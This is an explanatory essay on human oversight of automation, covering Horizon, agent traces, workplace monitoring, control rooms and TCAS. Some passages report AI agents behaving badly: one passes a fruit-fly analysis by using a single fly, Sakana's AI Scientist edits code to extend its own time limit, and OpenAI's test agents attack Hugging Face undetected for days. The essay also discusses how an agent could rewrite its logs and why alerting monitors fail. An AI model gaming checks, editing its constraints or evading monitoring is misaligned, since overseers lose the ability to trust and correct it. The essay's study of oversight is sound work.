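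In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. A tamper-evident log would have revealed any change to an old entry, provided that somebody outside Fujitsu held the earlier roots, but not a new transaction that a Fujitsu engineer inserted under a subpostmaster's name. To detect that, each subpostmaster would have needed a personal key to sign transactions. Even then, the Dalmellington transfer would probably have gone in four times, each with a valid signature.

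In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of the remaining convictions. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

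In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers. Any new rule could apply very widely, because almost every trial now includes something a computer produced, such as a text message. If every such item needed a certificate, people would sign the certificates without checking them. A duty to disclose known bugs and hand over the underlying data would be narrower, and it would probably have helped Misra more.

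### Ninety messages for one trivia question

The Horizon defendants had too little data, but people who oversee AI agents often have more than they can read. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out steps towards a goal by using tools. The log of one run, called a trace, contains the agent's steps, its tool calls and any messages it exchanged with other agents.

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied runs of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. One plans and directs the others, and the rest write code, run it, read files and browse the web. The researchers gave the team a trivia question: among the American cities where presidents were born, which two lie farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace.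 Their answer was wrong. (The correct one is Braintree and Honolulu.)

Six people with a background in computer science then looked for the faults in this run and in another about baseball statistics. They knew both the right answer and the agents' answer, which an overseer normally wouldn't. Even so, they spent an average of about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried their first change. In the baseball run, they found that the agents had misread a table and tended to default to a famous player's figures instead of the right player's. A reader who didn't know whose figures the question called for could easily have missed that.

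The researchers' own tool, AGDebugger, saves each agent's state before every message. A user can go back to any point, edit a message and let the agents continue. This makes the trace more useful than an ordinary log, because the user can test what would have happened if the plan had been clearer. The test is only approximate, since the tool cannot restore everything about a web page the agents visited, and a language model may respond differently the second time.

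Eight further participants each used the tool for 30 minutes on one of the two runs, with a list of known errors. They rated it highly, but only two of the eight got the agents to produce the exact right answer. In the earlier group, people described the errors just as well with a reduced version that could not rewind. The samples were small, and all the participants came from one technology company. A caseworker without their training would presumably find the tool harder to use. Newer agents may answer the trivia question easily, but people will give them longer tasks, which leave longer traces.

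### One fly in place of the group

A wrong answer gives people a reason to open the log, but Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a case in which the answer looked right. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off.

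The agent should have calculated the two averages for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead it picked one fly with plenty of data and used it to represent the rest. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

Suppose the task is to report the average speed of five flies, which move at 6, 9, 12, 14 and 19 millimetres per second. An agent that looks only at the third fly reports 12, which is the correct average, and gets full marks. One that looks only at the fifth reports 19 and fails. Looking at a single fly is an equally bad method in both cases, but the result reveals the problem only in the second.

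The team discovered the shortcut when it reviewed how the agent had reached its result. Ryo, the lead researcher (a pseudonym), called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". He could see this because he knew the laboratory's norm of computing a value for each fly before averaging. The trace recorded what the agent did, and every step in it could run without an error. But a step was missing, and a reader can only notice that if she knows the step should be there. Someone outside the field might even think it careful to choose the fly with the best data. One fly might have been enough for a different purpose, such as checking that the software had read the timing of the light correctly.

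Ryo described another fault that is even harder to see. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment of the fly's movement.

Once somebody has found such a fault, a program can check for it. The laboratory could reject any analysis that uses fewer flies than the data contain, or test the agents on flies whose speeds differ so much that no single fly resembles the average. The check would replace Ryo for that one fault, but somebody with his knowledge had to find the fault first, and the next shortcut may be different. The fieldwork comes from a single laboratory, so we cannot use it to estimate how often agents take such shortcuts.

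### Logs that an agent cannot edit or explain away

Passi and Singh advise against asking an agent to explain what it did as a way around reading a long trace. They cite 2025 research that found that the reasoning a language model writes out can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The explanation also comes from the party under investigation, so relying on it requires the same trust that the log was supposed to replace. A tool call recorded by the surrounding software is better evidence. If the software logged that the agent loaded data for one fly, an investigator can rely on that record regardless of what the agent later wrote about the group.

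A log can replace trust in an agent's word only if the agent cannot change the log. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent that can rewrite the code that constrains it might also be able to rewrite the file that records its actions. Tamper-evident logs suit this situation well if separate software writes the entries and sends the log's root hashes somewhere the agent cannot reach.

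Some defects in a log are easy for a machine to find. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads companies' answers to questionnaires about the AI Act. It looks for missing events, missing fields, logs kept for too short a time, logs filled in by hand, and logs that don't identify the version of the AI system. In a test on only nine AI systems, it made no mistakes about retention periods, where it just had to compare the stated period with the Act's six-month minimum. The system checks what companies report about their logs, not the logs themselves. A company could pass all these checks with a log of the fruit-fly analysis.

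Passi and Singh want developers of agents to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. This would shorten the search through 7,230 words, but the user would still have to recognise a bad step. They also want organisations, before adopting an agent, to secure a right to the relevant logs and to independent review, so that access does not depend on the developer's goodwill after something goes wrong. The Post Office had a contractual right to Fujitsu's data, but this did little to help Seema Misra. The same recommendation would give the benefits office a right to the developer's logs, but unless the claimant or her tribunal can demand them too, she would be in much the same position as the subpostmasters.

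## Can monitoring make people watch and take care?

A right to see the logs helps after something has gone wrong. An overseer is supposed to act before then, so she has to be paying attention. Employers now use cameras, sensors and software to check that she is.

The older way is to have another person nearby. Suppose two caseworkers in the benefits office share a desk. If one starts upholding suspensions without opening the bank statements, the other will probably notice, which is *detection*. A caseworker who expects her desk-mate to ask why she upheld a suspension is also more likely to make sure she has a good reason first. Psychologists call this expectation *felt accountability*.

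A device can detect lapses without making people more careful, or the reverse. A hidden camera detects lapses but makes nobody more careful, because nobody knows it is there. People may behave carefully in front of a dummy camera until they find out it is fake, even though it detects nothing.

### The camera in the test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself while Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

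The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data and video. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking would only make a crash less severe, and relied on Vasquez to step in.

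Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. They also found that a television show had been streaming on Vasquez's personal phone for the whole trip. Her lawyers disputed that she was watching it, though by their account she was also looking away from the road. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that they said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

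A camera facing the driver's seat recorded all of this. Vasquez must have known about it, because operators had to check before each trip that the dash cameras worked. But she doesn't seem to have felt that anyone would ask about her behaviour, and she had little reason to. Uber told the NTSB that managers checked footage at random, but it could not document how often. It conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

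Detection would have taken little effort. If an operator looks down for a third of a trip, the chance that ten still frames from random moments all show her looking up is (2/3)^10, or about 2%. A manager who looked at ten frames from a trip like the last one would almost certainly have seen the operator looking down. Operators also looked down at a tablet as part of their job, so he would then have had to watch some of the video, but this would have taken minutes.

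Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each vehicle. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made note-taking easier, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more vehicles. According to the NTSB's analysis, the second operator had provided a way to detect hazards and "a reminder of the vehicle operator's responsibilities". The desk-mate in the benefits office has the same two functions.

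Removing the second operator probably made the camera less useful too. Uber encouraged operators to report each other's violations, and managers mostly reviewed footage after such reports. Nobody sat next to Vasquez to report her, so managers lost their most likely reason to look at her footage. Uber justified the change by pointing to the tablet, so its managers may never have thought of the camera as a replacement for the second person. But the camera was the main thing left in the car that could have revealed a distracted operator, provided somebody watched the video.

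A more conscientious operator would not necessarily have solved the problem. The NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring on *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. People become worse at catching a system's failures as the system improves. After 73 trips on the same route, Vasquez had ample opportunity to learn that watching was usually unnecessary. Two operators could both become complacent, but each would have someone who could notice it.

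When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the vehicle and installed a camera system. The system sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. It may well be better than a colleague at catching a turned head, since a colleague can get bored or feel awkward about speaking up. But it can't detect whether someone who is facing the road is thinking about it. The report matters because the operator now knows that a particular person will see the lapse and may ask about it. The NTSB wrote that the changes only begin to address the failings in oversight, and it had no figures on whether operators became more attentive.

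The video also became evidence, and again people had to interpret it. Polk (2019), the attorney for another Arizona county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. She found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She also concluded that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what a person in the driver's seat would have seen. The road looks dark in the footage, but NTSB investigators who stood there at night found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough.

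Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, which raises the question of who should be held responsible when an operator fails at a job that people do badly. The camera had not made Vasquez careful, although it helped to hold her accountable after Herzberg's death.

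### Expecting to explain yourself

Uber's camera is a single case, and Vasquez might have ignored a colleague too. Better evidence on felt accountability comes from a group of psychologists who studied automation bias in the 1990s. They distinguished *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not point it out, from *commission errors*, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice although better information is available. A caseworker makes an omission error if she never looks at a wrongly paid claim because it scored 20, and a commission error if she upholds the suspension at a score of 86 without reading the bank statement.

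In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of people and reported benefits among those who perceived themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then ran a laboratory experiment with simulated flight tasks, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, while the commission errors came partly from a belief that the aid's judgement was superior.

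The effect was harder to produce in professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes went wrong. They again made some participants accountable, but this time it made no significant difference. When they went back over the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

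This is weaker evidence than the students' results, because a naturally careful pilot might both check more and say that she feels accountable. But if the pattern is real, an employer can't make people feel accountable just by telling them they are. A professional pilot may already feel answerable to her passengers and colleagues, so a researcher's instruction adds little. Similarly, an on-screen notice that the office logs her decisions would add little for an experienced caseworker. A weekly meeting in which she explains one of her decisions to a colleague might do more.

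What a caseworker has to answer for also matters. In the laboratory experiment, people had to account for the accuracy of their decisions. But a caseworker who has to explain only her overrides may stop making them, as Sterz and colleagues feared, and that would increase commission errors. To avoid this, an office could choose at random which decisions she has to explain, so that an agreement is as likely to be chosen as an override.

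In an Arizona State University thesis that cites the 2000 experiment, Wilkins points out that most studies of accountability concern people dealing with other people, and few look at people working with automation.

### After the hospital switched off the sensors

Hand-washing is a good test of whether a device can make people take care, because the rule is simple and staff have many chances a day to follow it. Yet hospital staff follow it less than half the time on average, according to *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015). The researchers' full study, published under the same title in 2017, examined a system that recorded whether each caregiver cleaned her hands when she should. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying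 hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

Hand-washing compliance rose sharply and then slowly declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) adds that after three years it had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring. That was still higher than before monitoring, and the researchers estimated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear at this rate. A system that improves hand washing for several years is worth having, even if its effect fades.

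Some units then stopped monitoring individuals but kept the sensors on the dispensers, so the researchers could see what staff did once nobody was tracking them by name. Hand-washing fell below where it had been before monitoring began, whereas it should have returned to that level if the system had merely added an incentive.

One explanation is that monitoring changed why people washed their hands. A nurse who once did it to protect vulnerable patients may have come to do it because the system was counting. When the counting stopped, she would have lost that reason, and her original one would have weakened. KevinMD says the programme seemingly sapped caregivers' own motivation. But the hospitals, not the researchers, presumably decided which units would stop monitoring. If they chose units whose managers had already lost interest in hand hygiene, that could explain part of the fall in handwashing.

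The removal test takes away the person to see whether the device can do her job. The finding suggests also taking away the device, to see whether people are still able and willing to do the job themselves. An employer can't learn this from the device's reports, because the figures look good while it is switched on. Devices break and supplier contracts end, so this is worth testing in one department before the employer relies on the device everywhere.

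Staats and colleagues warn managers that they cannot "monitor and forget". According to the UCLA Anderson Review, they also stress that the effect of monitoring depends on norms, culture and leadership. *The Invisible Eye?* describes a call-centre field study that fits this view. Employees handled calls better when their performance was assessed more often. The employer could record calls continuously however often it assessed them, but the recordings became feedback only when somebody used them in an assessment. The study can't rule out that better-run teams both assess more often and handle calls better.

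### Legal hours and faster trucks

Hand-washing at least measures something close to what the hospital wants. With American truck drivers, the rule and its purpose came apart.

From 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation required nearly all trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which record drivers' working hours and are harder to falsify than paper logbooks. The rule was meant to reduce crashes caused by tired drivers. The department forecast that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

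Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all crashes serious enough for federal records between January 2017 and September 2018. They used eight large carriers as a comparison. These carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. A bad winter or a busy year for freight should affect large and small carriers alike, so if small carriers changed more than the large ones when the rule arrived, the rule is a likely cause.

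Among carriers with a single truck, violations of working-hour limits fell by 43%, while violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes among small carriers did not fall relative to large carriers, and may have risen.

The researchers explain the pattern in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MH&L News article on an earlier version of the work. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they deliver, so a strict limit on hours cuts their income. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles by driving for 12 hours at 55 miles an hour, but recorded only 11 hours in her paper logbook. With the new device she has to stop after 11 hours, so she must average 60 miles an hour to cover the same distance, and her record of hours is now accurate and legal.

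She might be less tired, but that doesn't make her safer overall. The University of Arkansas summary describes the link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited, and the link between unsafe driving and those crashes as much stronger. Criminologists call this kind of shift, from a monitored offence to another, *offence displacement*.

CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes an analyst who doesn't accept the finding on speeding. He compared the eight months before April 2018, when strict enforcement began, with the eight months after, and found that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. He thinks drivers slowed down because many carriers bought systems that also report a truck's speed to the office. His comparison is weakened by a "before" period that includes more than three months in which the rule already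 applied. An industry-wide total can also fall while violations rise among the smallest carriers. But his explanation is compatible with offence displacement. An employer who can see a driver's speed will know if she speeds to make up lost hours, but a driver who owns her only truck has no employer to see it.

The device did not produce all of the improvement in working hours either. In the researchers' unadjusted figures, inspectors found intentional violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers before the rule, 8.0% in the first months of light enforcement, and 6.0% after April 2018, when penalties for driving without a device increased but the devices themselves worked as before.

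People can therefore follow a measured rule more closely without serving its purpose any better, when the measurement covers only one way of causing harm and the pressure to break the rule remains. In the benefits office, a manager might require a caseworker to review every suspension within two days. A caseworker with sixty files waiting could comply most quickly by upholding the doubtful suspensions. The office would meet its target, but the claimant with the doubled wage would get a wrong decision sooner. Measuring successful appeals as well would help, though it would miss claimants who don't know how to appeal. Giving each caseworker fewer files would reduce the time pressure that causes the problem.

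Research across many workplaces supports similar caution. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance overall, and found that monitoring increases stress however the employer designs it. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) also found essentially no effect on performance.

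Neither result contradicts the hospital study. Staats and colleagues measured compliance with one specific rule, while a meta-analysis averages over very different jobs and systems, so gains in some workplaces can cancel losses in others. The design of monitoring seems to matter for some outcomes. Workers view monitoring more favourably when it is open and less invasive. An earlier version of the work by Ravid and colleagues found no gain in performance when monitoring had no explicit purpose, so a camera installed just in case probably won't make anyone work better.

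### One real alert in about a hundred

Even if monitoring doesn't make people more careful, it could still find failures for them, though it does this poorly when failures are rare.

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions in a day, and one of them is bad, such as deleting a file that somebody needs. A monitor raises an alert for 99% of bad actions. It also raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces:

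- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 alerts about bad actions
- 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 alerts about harmless actions

That makes about 101 alerts, of which about one is real. At three minutes each, one person would need just over five hours to review them. With ten such agents, the organisation would need more than six people reviewing alerts full time.

The share of alerts that are real depends on what share of bad actions the monitor catches, how rare bad actions are, and how often harmless ones set off an alert. This surprises many people, because a monitor that catches 99% of bad actions sounds like one whose alerts are right 99% of the time. The table changes one assumption at a time.

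| Assumption, per 10,000 actions | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.99 | 99.99 | 1% | 5 hours |
| Detection rises to 100% | 1 | 99.99 | 1% | 5 hours |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 0.99 | 10 | 9% | 33 minutes |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 0.99 | 1 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 100 actions are bad instead of one | 99 | 99 | 50% | 10 hours |

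Better detection barely helps because the monitor already catches almost everything, but reducing false alarms helps a lot. The usual way to reduce them is to make the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more bad actions. A second monitor, perhaps an AI model, could instead recheck each alert. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would cut the 100 false alerts to one. In practice, both monitors may well flag the same harmless action for the same reason.

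The monitor still gives the reviewer a 99% chance of seeing the bad action, compared with about 1% if she picked 101 actions at random. Random checks would have been enough in Tempe, where the operator looked down for a third of the trip, but they are almost useless for finding a failure that happens once in 10,000 actions.

The difficult task now falls to the reviewer, who spends her day looking for one real problem among a hundred harmless ones. The NTSB found that people are very poor at this kind of task. If she dismisses one in five real alerts because they look like all the others, the system as a whole catches 79% of bad actions instead of 99%, even though the monthly report may correctly state that staff reviewed every alert.

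One remedy is for the organisation to mix made-up bad actions into the ones the overseer reviews. This would show how many the overseer misses and provide something to find. It would also add to the workload, and somebody would need to go through the misses with the overseer, or the results would be more figures that nobody reads. The alternative is to switch alerts off, as Cloudflare in effect did for some of its own domains when alerts about routine certificates overwhelmed its staff.

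In July 2026, outsiders again noticed a problem before the organisation responsible did. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

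These dates suggest that an organisation shouldn't rely on its own monitors to learn what its agents are doing, though the dates alone don't show whether OpenAI lacked an alert or someone who understood what an alert meant. The people affected by the agents may know first, and they need a way to reach someone who can check whose agents are responsible and stop them.

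## Can technical systems coordinate the people who oversee?

Oversight needs coordination whenever more than one person is involved. Coordination connects the people who notice a failure, as Hugging Face's staff did, with the people who can stop it.

CSCW researchers study two parts of coordination. *Awareness* means knowing what your colleagues are doing, in enough detail to fit your own work around it. *Articulation work* is the continual fitting together of separate tasks, which no plan fully specifies. In the benefits office, a caseworker who knows that her colleague took the call about the late payroll has awareness. When the two of them settle who will ring the employer back, they are doing articulation work. In *Control Rooms* (2011), Martin reviews this research and notes that system designers often paid little attention to articulation work. One reason may be that it leaves little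 to see when it goes well, since nobody records the duplicate call that two caseworkers avoided making.

### Phone calls for two listeners

Heath and Luff's *Collaboration and control* (1992) studied the control rooms of the London Underground. On the Bakerloo Line, a controller tried to keep the trains evenly spaced and running close to a paper timetable, while an information assistant at the same desk made announcements to passengers. Both could see the fixed line diagram, a strip of lights that showed where the trains were.

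Suppose the controller rings a driver and tells him to wait because the train ahead has a fault. The assistant overhears the controller's half of the call, looks at the diagram and, without being asked, starts telling passengers about the delay. Controllers made this easier by phrasing their calls partly for the colleague who was listening. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of an earlier conference paper on the study, adds that controllers muttered the numbers while reworking the timetable, so the assistant could follow the change as it happened.

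Colleagues also caught each other's lapses this way. Once, a controller on the phone was ignoring a crisis on the line, and the assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the diagram and a monitor to get his attention. A glance lets the controller find the problem himself, so the assistant can correct him without taking over his job.

A display of train positions can't replace all this, because it shows that a train has stopped but not that the controller has already decided to turn the next one round. Even with the display and the overheard remarks, people needed to know what had gone wrong earlier in the day to understand each other's hints.

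Heath and Luff warned that separate screens would reduce awareness, because colleagues could no longer see where someone was looking. But they did propose an electronic timetable that controllers could mark with a pen, so that every user would get each change immediately. Software might later predict what a change would do to the service.

Ackerman drew on control-room research of this kind when he argued that people like to know who else is around. The Underground study shows in detail how a few people coordinated, but it doesn't measure whether they made fewer mistakes than people in separate rooms would have. Some rail managers still think a shared room is worthwhile. In Exchange Extra's *There are new roles and new surroundings for some of our colleagues*, a London train service response controller describes moving into the same room as the signallers of Network Rail, which runs the tracks.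 He says the response to incidents has already improved. He had been there only a few weeks and was talking to a staff magazine, so I wouldn't put much weight on his verdict.

### What a strip of paper carried

For a long time, air traffic controllers coordinated using paper. A printer produced a *flight strip* for each flight, listing the aircraft, its route, its height and when it should pass certain points. Controllers kept the strips on a board near the radar screen and wrote changes on them by hand.

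Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992), in *From ethnographic record to system design*, used fieldwork in air traffic control to specify features of cooperative work that engineers risk overlooking. According to *Multiple Representations of Information*, a short account of the fieldwork, the controllers worked in groups of five, and everyone in a group could see and overhear the others. A companion account, *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, treats the flight strip as a record of every change to a flight. Martin explains that colleagues could tell from a strip who had made which decision, and they pushed a problem strip out of line so the whole group would notice it.

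*Is Paper Safer?* (Mackay, 1999) draws on four months of following a team of air traffic controllers near Paris, including nights and weekends, and on visits to seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. In the Paris team, a radar controller talked to the pilots and a planning controller organised the incoming flights. If a new flight could wait, the planner kept its paper strip on her own side of the desk. If it needed attention soon, she moved the strip to the edge of her colleague's view, and if it was urgent, she put it right in front of him. He could still finish what he was doing first. An electronic alert can also signal urgency, but it will interrupt a controller mid-sentence unless it can detect that he is speaking.

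Controllers also used the strip to establish who was responsible for an aircraft. When traffic grew too heavy for one desk, they divided the airspace and carried some of the strips to another desk. Everyone recognised that whoever picked up a strip was now responsible for that aircraft. The three caseworkers in the benefits office each assume that another is handling the claim, and they have no similar way to establish who is responsible for it.

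The engineers Mackay spoke to thought the strips mattered because of the information printed on them, so they put that information on a screen. Their prototypes divided the controllers' tasks more sharply, which left fewer chances for one to check the other. A controller can also write on a paper strip while looking up at the radar and reaching for the phone with her other hand. Some designers saw no functional difference between writing on a strip and choosing an item from a menu.

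Mackay's host at the Maastricht centre told her that the controllers had switched to electronic strips, but over two days she saw only one person use them, a student taking his qualification test. The others said the strips arranged themselves automatically, "making them useless". This makes sense if moving the strips is part of the work. A controller who puts two strips side by side has noticed that the aircraft may come into conflict, but when software sorts the strips for her, she can look at the same arrangement without noticing the possible conflict.

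Maastricht did manage without paper strips in its simplest sectors. Traffic there was one-way, and each aircraft stayed for two to five minutes. Over Paris, aircraft flew in both directions along crossing routes and stayed for 25 minutes or more. Maastricht's controllers had little to plan, so they could mostly react to the radar. Even so, they all kept handwritten notes on the backs of old flight strips.

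Mackay's case for paper has weaknesses. She concedes that its safety benefits are largely unmeasured, and much of her evidence comes from controllers who liked paper and had the power to reject systems they didn't like. Paper can also be misplaced, as when one busy student put a strip in his pocket and couldn't remember where it was when he needed it.

Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020) report in *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* that digital strips have since replaced paper in Europe's control centres for lower airspace. Berndtsson and Normark (1999), who studied the Copenhagen centre, had concluded in *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips* that further computerisation could succeed if it preserved the ways existing tools helped controllers coordinate. Many digital systems now let controllers drag the strips into order and write on them with a pen, which restores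 some of the control that Maastricht's self-arranging strips took away.

International Airport Review's *Automating ATM* describes a system that drops strips altogether. Its developers introduced it in stages and kept a clear division between human and machine tasks. The account comes from a trade magazine, and such magazines rarely dwell on what users lost. But after twenty years of digital strips, it would be hard to argue that controllers needed the paper itself. They needed to see and shape each other's work, and a well-designed screen can replace paper for that purpose while controllers continue to work alongside each other.

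### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry, is the strongest example of a device that replaces coordination between people. Two pilots on a collision course have no time to reach each other by radio and agree who will climb, so TCAS makes that choice for them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study of a collision, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, explains how the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works. Each aircraft has a transponder, a radio that automatically answers signals from the ground and from other aircraft. TCAS uses the replies to work out how far away another aircraft is, how high it is flying and how fast it is approaching. It then estimates when the two will be closest.

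For aircraft flying straight at each other, this is the distance divided by the closing speed. Suppose they are 6 nautical miles apart and each flies at 450 knots, or 450 nautical miles an hour. Together they close at 900 knots:

6 ÷ 900 = 1/150 of an hour = 24 seconds

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* when 48 seconds remain, which is 12 miles at this speed. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the other crew might make the same move. With 35 seconds left, at 8.75 miles, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken instruction such as "climb" or "descend". By 6 miles, the crews should have been responding for 11 seconds.

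The two units make sure that the instructions differ, so nobody has to negotiate. Whichever unit selects a direction first sends the other a message that rules out the same choice. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches to the opposite one.

Suppose both crews take five seconds to react and then climb or descend at the standard 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. In the remaining 30 seconds, one aircraft climbs 750 feet and the other descends 750 feet, so they pass 1,500 feet apart. If both crews had chosen to descend, the aircraft would still be at the same height.

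TCAS passes the removal test for this task. Even if the two crews couldn't communicate at all, their aircraft would still get opposite instructions. The only choice to coordinate is which aircraft climbs and which descends, and both crews want the same outcome. The system doesn't have to determine why the aircraft are on a collision course or who is at fault. But the pilots still have to follow the instructions.

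### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
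| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller is busy with another flight |
| 8 | TCAS issues a stronger instruction to climb to the Tupolev |

Only the Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions. The copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft kept descending and collided, killing all 71 people on board. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would not have collided.

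Each crew did what its training required. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on FAA guidance that crews must respond to a resolution advisory immediately. The TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots described the system in one place as a backup to air traffic control, and elsewhere stressed following it even against a controller's instructions. TCAS depends on two crews making complementary moves, but it had gone into service without a worldwide agreement on whether crews must follow its advisories.

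TCAS also coordinated the aircraft only with each other. The controller had no display of its instructions to the crews, so he didn't know he was contradicting them when he repeated his order. The German investigators later recommended that TCAS also send its resolution advisories to controllers.

That night the controller had also lost most of what a control room normally provides. His colleague was resting, which management accepted on quiet nights. A late flight to a nearby airport forced the controller to keep moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had taken the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system out of service, and the backup phone system was programmed incorrectly. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his display and rang Zurich three times without getting through. At the centre Mackay studied near Paris, the night controllers for the eastern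 and western sectors always sat side by side, partly so that neither would fall asleep.

A near-collision 17 months earlier had given warning of the danger. In January 2001, a Japan Air Lines crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend although TCAS had called for a climb, while the other aircraft descended in response to its own TCAS. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but a violent last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators made their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, a few weeks after Überlingen.

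The German investigators asked ICAO to give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO strengthened its procedures from November 2003, stressing that pilots must follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Engineers also improved the device, and a version published in 2008 can reverse its instructions in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or descending together.

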